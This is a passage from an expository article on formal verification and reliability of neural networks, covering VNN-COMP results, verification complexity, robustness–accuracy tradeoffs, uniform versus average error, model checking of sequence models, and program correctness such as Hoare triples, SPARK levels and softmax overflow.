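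A failed search for violations isn't a proof either. The SoundnessBench benchmark contains networks with counterexamples that its designers deliberately made hard for standard search methods to find. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple tool using the standard gradient-based search found none of them, while the tool that won the competition found 45. Because these counterexamples were designed to be hard to find, we can't infer from this result how often ordinary networks have violations that the standard search would miss.

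The remaining option is to prove the constraint after training. A verifier analyses the finished network and either finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. If the verifier is sound, a proof gives the same guarantee as an architecture that enforces the constraint, though only for that network and domain. Penalties alone give no guarantee, but they are useful alongside proof because training for robustness tends to produce networks that are easier to verify.

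### A proof by hand

A specification might require that f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) never exceed 1.5 for any x from 0 to 2. We can try to prove this with interval arithmetic, which computes lower and upper bounds for each part of a calculation.

The first term, ReLU(x), lies in [0, 2]. Since x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], the second term, ReLU(x − 1), lies in [0, 1]. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives [0 − 1, 2 − 0], or [−1, 2]. Every output falls in this range, but the range is too wide to prove the constraint because interval arithmetic does not account for both terms using the same x. An output of 2 would need x = 2 in the first term and x ≤ 1 in the second.

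Splitting the domain at x = 1 gives the exact range. From 0 to 1, the first term is x and the second is zero, so f(x) = x and the outputs fill [0, 1]. From 1 to 2, both ReLUs return their inputs, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The range is therefore [0, 1], and the constraint holds.

Splitting alone would not have given this answer. On [1, 2], subtracting [0, 1] from [1, 2] with interval arithmetic gives [0, 2], so the upper bound does not improve. Cutting [1, 2] into pieces of width h would give [1 − h, 1 + h] on each piece. Pieces of width 0.5 would prove the limit of 1.5, but no finite number of pieces would prove a limit of 1. Treating each piece as a linear function gives the exact answer because the two x's cancel.

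Bounding ReLU(x − 1) between two straight lines also gives the exact range of f, without splitting. For every x, ReLU(x − 1) is at least α(x − 1) for any slope α between 0 and 1. ReLU(x) equals x over the whole domain, so f(x) is at most x − α(x − 1). The maximum of this bound is 2 with α = 0 and 1.5 with α = 0.5. With α = 1, the bound equals 1 everywhere. On this domain, ReLU(x − 1) also never exceeds x/2, so f(x) is at least x/2 and hence never negative.

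### Branch and bound, and the difficulty of exact verification

The strongest verifiers combine these methods in a procedure called branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds on the output over a region of inputs, often using straight lines whose slopes it adjusts to tighten the bounds. If the bounds prove that the constraint holds, it is done with that region. If it finds an input that violates the constraint, it stops the search and reports that input as a counterexample. Otherwise it splits the region and repeats the procedure on each part.

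A verifier can split the range of an input, which works well when there are only a few inputs. For an image with thousands of pixels, it usually splits on a neuron instead, into one case where the neuron's ReLU returns its input and another where it returns zero. Once a case fixes every ReLU, the network is linear within that case, and linear programming finds the exact maximum. For ReLU networks, such a verifier can be complete as well as sound, meaning that it always gives an answer if it has enough time.

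Verification may take a very long time, because n undecided neurons can produce up to 2^n cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so it could have up to about 2 × 10^90 cases. Good bounds rule out most cases before the verifier examines them, but nobody has found a method that avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. To see why, consider 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to many variables makes every clause in a list hold. A clause might be "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. A network can compute one such term for each clause and output the sum as its first output, which is zero exactly when every clause holds.

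The network's inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, which have no meaning in logic. For each variable x, the expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive in between. The sum of these expressions is a second output that is zero only when all the inputs are 0 or 1. Deciding whether some input makes both outputs zero is therefore the same as solving 3-SAT. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would also solve 3-SAT quickly, along with thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

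Deciding whether a counterexample exists is in NP as well as NP-hard, so it is NP-complete. If we know which ReLUs return zero at a counterexample, linear programming can check in polynomial time whether such a counterexample exists.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and a particular network may be easy to verify. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them. Whether f belongs to C depends only on f, but the difficulty of proving it also depends on how the network expresses f. In another benchmark, Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen rewrote networks so that they computed the same function with more undecided neurons. The two best tools solved all 120 instances, but the next two solved 108.

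### What verifiers could prove in 2026

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, gives the best public measure of what these tools can do. The organisers run each tool on the same instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit, often around two minutes. A benchmark enters the main track if at least half the participants vote for it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 benchmarks qualified that year. In 2026, the number of qualifying benchmarks rose to 24, and the number of ranked tools rose from 7 to 13.

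The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. But 1,080 of the instances came from one benchmark of very small text classifiers, and the winner solved every one of them. Without that benchmark, its share falls to 91%. Its results on some of the others vary widely:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
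|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Verification has progressed most on ACAS Xu. When Katz and colleagues first checked these properties, runs took seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. A quarter of the instances had counterexamples, so the networks break some of the rules the system's engineers wrote for them.

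A separate benchmark tested whether ACAS Xu networks are monotone, and four tools found violations in all 50 instances. Ladner and colleagues had not received a description of this benchmark when they wrote their report, so it is unclear whether anyone expected the networks to be monotone.

VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner proved every VGG16 property and only 62% of the transformer ones. Size alone therefore doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, multiply computed values together and use smooth non-linear functions, both of which are harder to bound than ReLUs. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the transformer benchmark excludes images that a simple method could easily verify, and some VGG16 properties allow only one pixel to change.

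Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. But the benchmark also excluded nearly every image with a known counterexample, so a faulty tool that always answered "proved" might receive a perfect score. The benchmark's designers warn that it may fail to reveal unsound tools. ACT lost points for ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere in the main track.

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one such answer. An early-stage tool with a last-minute bug in its output code gave the most, 955. The winner gave one, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. Giving no such answers is a good result, but one competition cannot establish that the tool is sound.

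Komendantskaya notes that even complete verifiers are prone to bugs and numerical imprecision. In the long term, the competition's organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check. For now, a "proved" verdict depends on large, complicated software, and the competition's penalties are a reason to run more than one tool.

### The complexity results for transformers

Verification is also harder in theory when the network is a transformer that reads text. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding whether there is any text that a given transformer accepts. Many verification problems have this form. For example, to verify that a filter never accepts a message containing a forbidden pattern, we check whether it accepts any message with that pattern.

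Sälzer and colleagues proved that the question is undecidable for one class of transformer encoders, which read a text without generating one. This means that no program can answer it correctly for every transformer in the class. The proof relies on texts of unlimited length, computations of unlimited precision, and a version of the attention mechanism that picks out the highest-scoring positions. The question remains undecidable even if the precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

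If we limit the length of the text, a program can in principle try every possibility, so the question becomes decidable. Its complexity then depends on how we write the limit, because complexity theory measures difficulty relative to the length of the problem's description. A limit of 1,000 takes four digits in ordinary notation but 1,000 marks in a tally. The problem is NP-complete if we use a tally and NEXPTIME-complete if we use ordinary notation, in which case provably no polynomial-time method can solve every instance.

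Real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. Sälzer and colleagues show that this also makes the question decidable, even for texts of any length, but that it remains NEXPTIME-hard in general. The results therefore rule out a practical method that is automatic, sound and complete for all the transformers people run, but they don't rule out verification altogether. A sound verifier that sometimes gives no answer is still possible, and the transformer verifiers that Sälzer and colleagues surveyed were all incomplete.

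The vision transformers in VNN-COMP take images of a fixed size, so the undecidable case does not apply to them. No benchmark in the main track involves a model that generates text.

### When the constraint is wrong

A proof shows that a model satisfies a constraint, but the constraint may be a bad description of what we want. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the right label changes from A to B at 0.50. A verifier proves that a model gives label A to every input within 0.1 of 0.45. The proof is valid, and it guarantees that the model is wrong on every input from 0.50 to 0.55.

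Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found the same problem in published models. They altered images of handwritten digits by amounts within the radius that the models' certificates covered. People gave the altered images new labels, but the models kept the old ones, as the certificates had guaranteed. Making the models less sensitive to small changes had also made them insensitive to changes that affected which digit people saw.

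A smaller radius reduces this risk, but the guarantee may then cover very little. One VNN-COMP benchmark concerns indoor object recognition when a camera moves slightly. The winner proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties, but these cover only tiny movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre, and a robot's camera will move much further.

A related difficulty is defining the domain. We want a model to behave well on all realistic inputs, and we don't care what it does with images of random static. But Cordeiro and colleagues note that usually nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the set of realistic inputs. The usual substitute is a collection of small regions around the examples in a dataset, which leaves out realistic inputs far from every example and may include inputs that could never occur.

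The text classifiers in VNN-COMP illustrate the second problem. Their designers took a sentence, generated variations with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around these points and asked whether the classifier gave every point in the box the right label. The winner proved this for 418 boxes and found violations in 662. A violation may be at a point that corresponds to no sentence, so users might never encounter it. A proof might also cover a point that belongs to a sentence with a different meaning.

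The objection is much weaker for ACAS Xu. Its inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can say which distances, angles and speeds count as a head-on approach without consulting a dataset. Property 3 could still be badly chosen, but people who know about aircraft can debate it directly. A constraint is most informative when the people who wrote it had reasons that don't depend on the training data, and this is rarely true of fixed radii around photographs.

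### Whether robustness costs accuracy

A true constraint can make learning easier. In the earlier blacklist example, the training code chose from 1,000 words and needed about 69,600 messages. Suppose that the words form 500 pairs of singular and plural, and that the right blacklist contains either both words of a pair or neither. If the programmer builds this symmetry into the model, the number of candidates falls from 2^1000 to 2^500, and the same formula gives about 35,000 messages.

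Robustness is more controversial. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a classification problem in which no model can be both highly accurate and robust. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature matches the label most of the time, say 95%, and is the opposite otherwise. There are also many weak features, each following a bell curve centred slightly above zero for one label and slightly below for the other.

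With 10,000 weak features, a standard deviation of 1 and centres at 0.03 and −0.03, a model that averages the features is right 99.9% of the time, because the noise cancels out. But if an attacker can move every feature by 0.06, the centres switch sides and accuracy drops to 0.1%. A model that relies on the strong feature alone is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

No other way of combining the features avoids the conflict. An attacked input whose strong feature is correct looks exactly like an ordinary input from the other class whose strong feature is incorrect. The model must give both the same label, so whenever it is right about the attacked input, it is wrong about the ordinary one. The attacked inputs of this kind are 19 times as common as the ordinary ones. Accuracy under attack can therefore be at most 19 times the ordinary error rate, so a model with 99% ordinary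 accuracy can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied that real image datasets don't look like this. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, any two images with different labels differ by at least about 0.21 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual radius of 8/255 is only about 0.03. A function that gives each point the label of the nearest image would therefore be right on every image in the collection and robust at that radius. Yang and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods, which generalise poorly from the training images to new ones.

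The two results are compatible because Tsipras and colleagues built a problem whose classes overlap, while Yang and colleagues measured images whose classes are well separated. The dispute is about which case resembles the data in use. The separation argument concerns only distances between images in a finite collection, so it does not show that a training method can find a suitable function, or that every point near a photograph of a cat still looks like a cat.

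In practice, classifiers designed for certified robustness are still much less accurate than ordinary ones, which label well over 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The 2026 competition included image classifiers that its designers describe as the state of the art in certified robustness. For a radius of 2/255, their standard network labelled 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness for 66.0%. At 8/255, those figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

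Some of the shortfall reflects the limits of verifiers rather than of the models. At 2/255, a wider version of the network was more accurate than the standard one, at 85.4%, but had a lower certified score, at 60.3%. However, the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the images for the wider network, against 6.6% for the standard one. If both networks were robust on all their undecided images, the wider one would lead by 74.6% to 72.6%, so we cannot tell from the certified scores alone which network is more robust.

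Models lose less accuracy when developers require only resistance to known attacks, without a proof. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard set of attacks at 8/255. They predicted that larger models and more data would slowly raise accuracy until it levelled off at about 90%. From a small study, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because the attacks had altered some images so much that the original labels no longer fitted.

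No one has shown that the rest of the loss is unavoidable for photographs, or found a training method that removes it. But if the estimate for people is right, perfect robustness at 8/255 requires the wrong label for some images, and the constraint causes the loss of accuracy on those images.

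## What a low average error says about individual inputs

A held-out test bounds a model's average error, but the person using the model is applying it to one particular input. Suppose the right output for each input x is a number g(x) and the model returns f(x), so the error at x is |f(x) − g(x)|. The average error is the mean of these errors over the inputs, and the uniform error is the largest of them. Mathematicians call these the L¹ and L^∞ distances between f and g.

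If the uniform error is 0.01, the average error is at most 0.01 under every distribution of inputs in the domain. Imaizumi (2023), in *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression*, gives this as one reason to study uniform error, since the inputs a model receives in use may follow a different distribution from the training data. A low average error does not guarantee a low uniform error. If f equals g except for a triangular spike of height 1 and width w, the uniform error is 1, but the average error over an interval of length 1 is w/2, which approaches 0 as the spike narrows.

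A low average error limits the share of inputs that can have large errors. If the average error is A, the share of inputs with an error of at least a is at most A/a, because a larger share would push the average above A. With an average of 0.0028, for example, at most 2.8% of inputs are off by 0.1 or more. We can't tell from the average which inputs these are, or how far off the worst one is.

This matters most when someone else chooses the input. Goodfellow and Papernot point out in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that a test that finds n failures shows that at least n exist, but a security engineer needs to know that there are no others.

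### Spikes between the samples

Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, trained a 22-layer ReLU network on 1,000 random, noise-free samples of the function log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x), then measured its error at about 17 million random points. The average error was 0.0028. The largest was 0.19, which is 68 times the average and about 6% of the function's range of about 3 units.

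They also proved that no training procedure can avoid this problem in general. Suppose the target may be any ReLU network with d inputs, L layers of width up to 3d, and coefficients no larger than c. A procedure that recovers every such target to within a uniform error of 1/1024 needs at least

2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2))

samples. For d = 15, c = 2 and L = 7, this is about 10^160, far more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe, although such a network has only about 11,000 parameters. The result also covers procedures that choose each sample in the light of earlier ones. If we measure the error by its root mean square instead, which is another kind of average, the number of samples needs to grow only polynomially with d.

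The proof places a spike between the samples. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) gives a short version. If you take any m samples from a d-dimensional unit cube and pick another point at random, then with probability at least one half, every sample differs from that point by more than ¼·m^(−1/d) in some coordinate. For a million samples with 15 inputs each, this distance is about 0.1, so a cube with sides of about 0.2 around the point contains no samples.

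A ReLU network can compute a spike that fits inside the empty cube and is zero everywhere else. All the sampled values are then zero whether the spike points up or down, so the training procedure must return the same model in both cases. In at least one case, that model is wrong by at least the height of the spike. The average error barely changes, because the spike covers less than 1/m of the whole input cube.

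Deeper networks can produce much taller and steeper spikes because each layer can multiply the values it receives. Halving the guaranteed error requires samples about twice as close together in every direction. With d inputs, that takes about 2^d times as many samples, or about 33,000 times as many for 15 inputs.

Much of the 10^160 figure comes from the scale of the outputs. With the dimensions in the example, the class includes spikes billions of units tall, and the theorem requires an error below a thousandth of one unit. If we instead require an error of 1/1024 of the height of the tallest spike in the proof, the same bound gives 8^15, or about 35 trillion, samples. This number still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but it no longer depends on depth.

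### What the theorem assumes

Berner and colleagues assume that we know nothing about the target except the class of networks it belongs to. They prove a worst-case result, that every procedure does badly on at least one target in the class, but leave open whether it does badly on typical ones. Their experiments give some evidence that ordinary training runs into the same difficulty. In 8,640 runs, they trained networks to imitate target networks with random coefficients. In the hardest case with one input and 100 samples, even the best imitation had a largest error about 11 times its average error, because the target had spikes that fell between samples.

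Grohs and colleagues extend the limit from networks to functions that small networks can approximate very closely. For such functions, the guaranteed uniform error cannot shrink faster than m^(−1/d), however good the approximations are. A good approximation may therefore exist even when there are too few samples to find it.

Other kinds of knowledge make the problem much easier. If the target is a polynomial in one variable of degree less than m, then m samples determine it exactly, so the uniform error can be zero. Knowing how smooth the target is also helps, even when the observations are noisy. Imaizumi studies this case using adversarial training. The usual form of adversarial training never converges to the right function, because it compares the model's output at a shifted input with an observation made at the original input. Imaizumi's version first smooths the observations, for example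 by averaging neighbouring ones, and then achieves the best possible rate for uniform error.

For smooth functions, that rate is the same as the best rate for average error, apart from a logarithmic factor. The large gap that Berner and colleagues found therefore depends on allowing targets with sharp spikes. Even for smooth functions, both rates become slower as the number of inputs, d, grows.

### From average error to uniform error

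A limit on how fast the error changes lets us convert an average error into a bound on the largest error. Let e(x) be the error when the input is a single number x between 0 and 1, and suppose e has Lipschitz constant K, so moving x by r changes the error by at most K·r. If the largest error is h, the error at distance r from the peak is at least h − K·r. The graph of e therefore lies on or above a triangle of height h that reaches zero at distance h/K from the peak.

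If the peak is at an end of the interval, only one side of the triangle lies inside, with area h²/(2K). A peak anywhere else leaves at least this much area inside the interval, provided that h/K is at most 1. When all inputs are equally likely, the average error A equals the area under e, so A ≥ h²/(2K), and

h ≤ √(2K·A).

Berner and colleagues do not report K for their network. If we assume K = 50, an average error of 0.0028 gives a bound of √0.28, or about 0.53. The measured peak of 0.19 is well below this. If the peak is far enough from the ends, both sides of the triangle contribute to the average error, and the bound falls to √(K·A), or about 0.37.

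With d inputs, the triangle becomes a pyramid. If K limits the change in error relative to the largest change in any one input, the same reasoning gives

h ≤ ((d + 1)·K^d·A)^(1/(d+1)).

The table applies this formula to an average error of 0.0028. The last column shows how small the average would have to be to guarantee that no error exceeds 0.53 when K = 50.

| Inputs | Bound for K = 1 | Bound for K = 50 | Average needed for a bound of 0.53 |
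|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.53 | 2.8 × 10^(−3) |
| 2 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 2.0 × 10^(−5) |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6.1 | 1.6 × 10^(−7) |
| 10 | 0.73 | 26 | 8.6 × 10^(−22) |

With K = 50, the bound for two inputs is already about as large as the range of the function in the experiment. With ten inputs, no realistic test could establish an average error low enough for the bound to be useful. A spike in many dimensions has very little volume, so it adds almost nothing to the average error even when its sides are not steep.

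The conversion also needs a value for K, which depends on both the model and the target. A developer can limit the model's slope through its architecture or its training. For a trained ReLU network, multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance gives a valid but often very loose limit. A limit on the target's slope has to come from knowledge of the subject, such as how fast a temperature can change.

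Finally, the inputs must cover the domain. If a region receives only a tenth of the probability it would have under a uniform distribution, the bound on the error at any one input there is about three times as large. If a region has no probability, the average error does not limit the error there.

### Would an optimal model ever produce an invalid output?

For models that generate text or plans, a bad error on a single input may be an output that breaks a rule. In *Dr. Neurosymbolic*, a memo for researchers used to logic-based AI, Asai (2022) argues that a model at the statistical optimum never makes such errors. Asai calls an output invalid if its true probability is zero, and valid otherwise. The goal of training is to find the model with the lowest log loss on the training examples.

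The best model must give invalid outputs zero probability, even though the training data contain no examples of what to avoid. If it gave them a total probability C, we could set those probabilities to zero and divide all the others by 1 − C. The probabilities would still add up to 1, and every training example would become more likely, since real examples are valid, so the original model would not have been the best.

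The proof assumes that the data contain only valid examples, that the model can represent any distribution, and that training reaches the exact optimum. If training falls short of the optimum, the model can still give invalid outputs some probability C. Removing those outputs would lower the log loss by −ln(1 − C), which is about C when C is small. A model whose loss is 0.01 nats above the optimum may therefore give invalid outputs a probability of about 1%.

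This is again an average over inputs. The excess loss could be one nat on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest, and for that 1% the model could produce invalid outputs 63% of the time.

Language models cannot reach this optimum exactly. They turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Any finite score gives a positive probability, so every sequence of tokens has some chance of appearing, unless rounding reduces a probability to zero. In the OR example, no finite coefficients reached the lowest loss for the same reason.

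The assumption of unlimited capacity is also a problem, because a model that can represent any distribution fits its training data best when it reproduces only the training examples. Asai therefore restricts the model so that it generalises, but the best model in a restricted class may give invalid outputs a positive probability. For example, if waiting times have a mean and standard deviation of one minute, the best-fitting normal distribution gives negative waits a 16% probability.

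Asai acknowledges that trained models can fail for reasons such as early stopping, insufficient data and over-generalisation. In the memo, Asai uses the argument to advise against training methods that would produce invalid outputs even at their ideal optimum. That is a reasonable way to choose a method, but it does not guarantee anything about a particular trained model.

### A process planner with perfect test accuracy

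In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) measured how much probability a trained model puts on outputs that an accuracy test does not cover. They studied a small version of GPT-2 that plans how to manufacture a part. It receives six features of the part, such as its geometry and tolerance, and generates a sequence of operations such as milling and grinding. Only 7,840 parts are possible, and the planner's developers had released eight versions trained on between 1% and 70% of those parts.

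From the 15% version onwards, the planner gave the right sequence for every part in the test set. The accuracy test used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. A user may instead sample each token according to its probability, which can produce different plans for the same part. The chance of a different plan grows with each token sampled. If the other tokens have a combined probability of 0.2% at each step, a 13-token plan differs from the greedy one about 2.6% of the time.

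For each test part, Spieker and colleagues built a tree of possible continuations. They followed every token with a probability of at least 0.5% and dropped paths whose total probability fell below 1 in 10,000. They then used a program called PRISM to add up the probabilities of the complete, well-formed plans that remained, and called the sum the probability of success. They also checked whether each plan put its shaping operation first and its finishing operations last.

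| Share of parts used in training | Test accuracy | Mean probability of success | Test parts with at least 0.90 probability of a correctly ordered plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.7% | 0.845 | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 0.907 | 57.6% |
| 20% | 100% | 0.922 | 70.5% |
| 30% | 100% | 0.949 | 97.1% |
| 50% | 100% | 0.968 | 100% |
| 70% | 100% | 0.974 | 100% |

Five versions have the same perfect accuracy but differ considerably in the last two columns. The figures in those columns are lower bounds, however. A value of 0.907 means that the search dropped 9.3% of the probability before reaching an outcome, so the true probability of success lies between 0.907 and 1.

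On a subsample of 200 parts, lowering the token threshold from 0.5% to 0.01% raised the figure for the 70% version only from about 0.975 to 0.981. Spieker and colleagues attribute the remaining 1.9% to valid alternative plans that are each very unlikely, but their theorem does not establish whether those plans are valid. From the 10% version onwards, they found no wrongly ordered plans among the paths they kept, but there could be some among the paths they dropped.

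Greedy decoding never produces these alternatives, so the accuracy test measures the right thing for a factory that uses it. If the factory samples plans instead, the choice of version matters more, and so does the sampling temperature, which controls how often unlikely tokens appear. For the 30% and 70% versions, at least 97% of parts met the ordering threshold at temperatures up to 1.0, but the share dropped sharply at 1.3.

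Spieker and colleagues did find many invalid outputs in a second model, a GPT-2 with 87 million parameters trained on the ZINC database to write molecules as strings of characters. They gave it 200 short openings and checked each complete string with RDKit, a chemistry program. For 181 of the openings, the model gave a retained probability to at least one complete string that did not describe a chemically possible molecule. Among the 90 openings that led to at least one valid molecule, about 66% of the probability on complete strings went to invalid ones. The openings were not a random sample and the search stopped after 20 tokens, so this percentage is not an estimate of how often the model fails in ordinary use.

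## Correctness as a program that runs without faults

Limits on average error and constraints both apply to the function a model computes. However good that function is, the program that computes it may crash, hang or return an undefined value. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced the Hoare triple, a form in which software engineers often state requirements for programs. A triple, now usually written {P} S {Q}, consists of a precondition P, a program S and a postcondition Q. It means that if P is true before S starts, Q will be true when S finishes.

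Hoare's example divides x by y using repeated subtraction, where all numbers are non-negative integers. The program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. As long as y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The postcondition is that x = r + y·q and r < y.

To prove the triple, we find a statement that stays true throughout the loop, in this case x = r + y·q. It holds at the start because x = x + y·0. Each pass replaces r with r − y and q with q + 1, and (r − y) + y·(q + 1) equals r + y·q, so the statement still holds. The loop stops only when y ≤ r is false, so r < y at the end.

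The proof needs no precondition, so it also applies when y is 0 and the program subtracts zero for ever. The triple is still true because it states only partial correctness, which covers only executions that finish. Total correctness also requires the program to finish. *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs* (Manna and Pnueli, 1975) extended Hoare's method to prove partial correctness and termination together. If we add the precondition y > 0 to the division program, r falls by at least 1 on every pass and never goes below zero, so the loop ends after at most x passes.

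Hoare's triples also leave out executions that stop because they exceed the machine's storage or its range of numbers. A program that crashes on every input therefore satisfies every partial-correctness requirement. Hoare thought it was probably better to prove this conditional kind of correctness and rely on the machine to give a warning when it had to abandon a program. A program is functionally correct if it is partially correct and free of crashes, hangs and undefined values.

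### Type safety and the SPARK levels

Many programming languages use types to rule out some run-time errors. A type describes a kind of value, such as a whole number or a piece of text. In a type-safe language, a program that passes the type checker cannot apply an operation to the wrong kind of value. For example, it cannot take the square root of a piece of text. Ordinary types don't prevent division by zero, because zero has the same type as other numbers.

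SPARK, a restricted version of the programming language Ada, comes with a tool that can prove the absence of such errors for every input without running the program. AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice*, a guide from the company that develops the tool, describes five levels of assurance, each building on the one before:

| Level | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Stone | The code stays within the SPARK language |
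| Bronze | The program never reads a variable before giving it a value, and data flow only as intended |
| Silver | No run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or writing outside an array |
| Gold | Key integrity properties, such as moving only between permitted states |
| Platinum | The code meets all its functional requirements |

The no-crash guarantee corresponds roughly to Silver, and functional correctness to Platinum. AdaCore recommends Silver as the default for critical software and describes Platinum as rare because of its cost. A program verified to Silver can still run out of memory.

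A procedure from IEEE SecDev's *SPARK Tutorial Slides* (2019) shows the difference between the two requirements. It replaces the character at a given position in a string. The precondition, that the string is not empty and the position lies inside it, prevents a run-time error. The postcondition is that the position now holds the new character. A procedure that did nothing would also run without error, but it would break the postcondition. A procedure that overwrote every character in the string with the new one would satisfy the postcondition, because it covers only one position.

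### Faults in machine-learning code

Most machine-learning programs are written in Python, which normally raises a type error only when it runs the faulty line. *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2022) lists crashes, hangs, running out of memory and corrupted data among the symptoms of bugs in such programs, along with poor performance and incorrect behaviour.

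Many crashes come from tensors, the arrays of numbers that these programs pass between operations. A program can multiply a 32 × 784 tensor by a 784 × 10 one, but it will crash if the second tensor has 780 rows. Some shape mistakes do not cause a crash. Suppose a program stores 32 predictions as a column and 32 true values as a plain list. When it subtracts one from the other, common libraries expand both to the same shape and return a 32 × 32 table of differences between every prediction and every true value. The program then averages the squares and trains without an error, but the loss is now lowest when the model predicts the average true value for every input.

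Memory and termination are harder to guarantee from the code alone. The memory a batch of texts needs depends on the longest text, so a program may run out of memory only when it reaches an unusually long one. A program on many processors may hang because one of them is waiting for a message that never arrives. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) lists jobs that hang among the failures that give no clear signal of their cause.

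A limit on the number of steps guarantees that a single loop ends, but the loop may end without a useful result. R's routine for the OR data stopped because of such a limit, even though no best-fitting coefficients existed.

### The softmax overflow

Undefined numbers often come from formulas that are correct on paper. The softmax function, for example, divides the exponential of each score, or logit, by the sum of all the exponentials. With the logits 89 and 0, the probabilities should be almost exactly 1 and 0.

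The largest number in the usual 32-bit format is about 3.4 × 10^38. The exponential of 88 is about 1.7 × 10^38, which fits, but the exponential of 89 is about 4.5 × 10^38, which does not. The computer replaces it with a special value for infinity. The sum is then infinity plus 1, which is again infinity, and the program tries to compute

∞ / ∞ and 1 / ∞.

The second result is 0. The first has no meaning, so the computer returns NaN, short for "not a number".

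Hoare described three ways for a machine to handle a whole number that is too large: stop, return the largest number available, or wrap round to zero. Floating-point arithmetic instead returns infinity and continues, and later calculations with infinity can produce a NaN ("not a number"). The program may not crash, but almost any calculation that uses a NaN returns another NaN, so a single NaN in the loss can spread to all the model's parameters in the next update.

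The program can avoid the overflow by first subtracting the largest logit from every logit. This divides every exponential by the same factor, which cancels out in the ratio. The logits become 0 and −89, their exponentials are 1 and about 2 × 10^(−39), and the resulting probabilities are correct. The method is safe for any finite logits. After the subtraction, no logit is above 0, so no exponential is above 1. The largest logit becomes exactly 0 and its exponential is 1, so the sum cannot be zero.

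The next step in the program may still fail. With the logits 200 and 0, the exponential of −200 is too small for the 32-bit format and rounds to zero. If the true label is the one with logit 0, the program computes the log loss as minus the logarithm of zero, which is infinite, although the right answer is 200. Computing the logarithm of the softmax directly from the shifted logits avoids this, as with the margin formula in the OR example.

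A narrower number format makes overflow more likely. The largest number in the 16-bit format float16 is 65,504, so even the exponential of 12 is too large. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the loss exploded repeatedly when the developers of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, trained in float16. They reduced the problem by limiting the size of updates and switching to bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about the same range as the 32-bit one but fewer digits.

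### Finding faults without running the program

A test with logits such as 2 and 0 would not reveal the overflow. A static analyser checks the code without running it and is designed to cover all inputs at once.

An analyser can check shapes by treating unknown sizes as symbols. If a program processes 1,000 examples in batches of 32, the first 31 batches are full and the last contains only 8. If one line works only for batches of 32, the program will run correctly 31 times and then crash. An analyser that gives the batch size the symbol b will find that the line requires b = 32, and can report the conflict before the first batch. Jiang and colleagues describe two research tools of this kind. PyTea uses constraints on library calls, mainly about the shapes of inputs and outputs, and NeuRI infers such constraints automatically.

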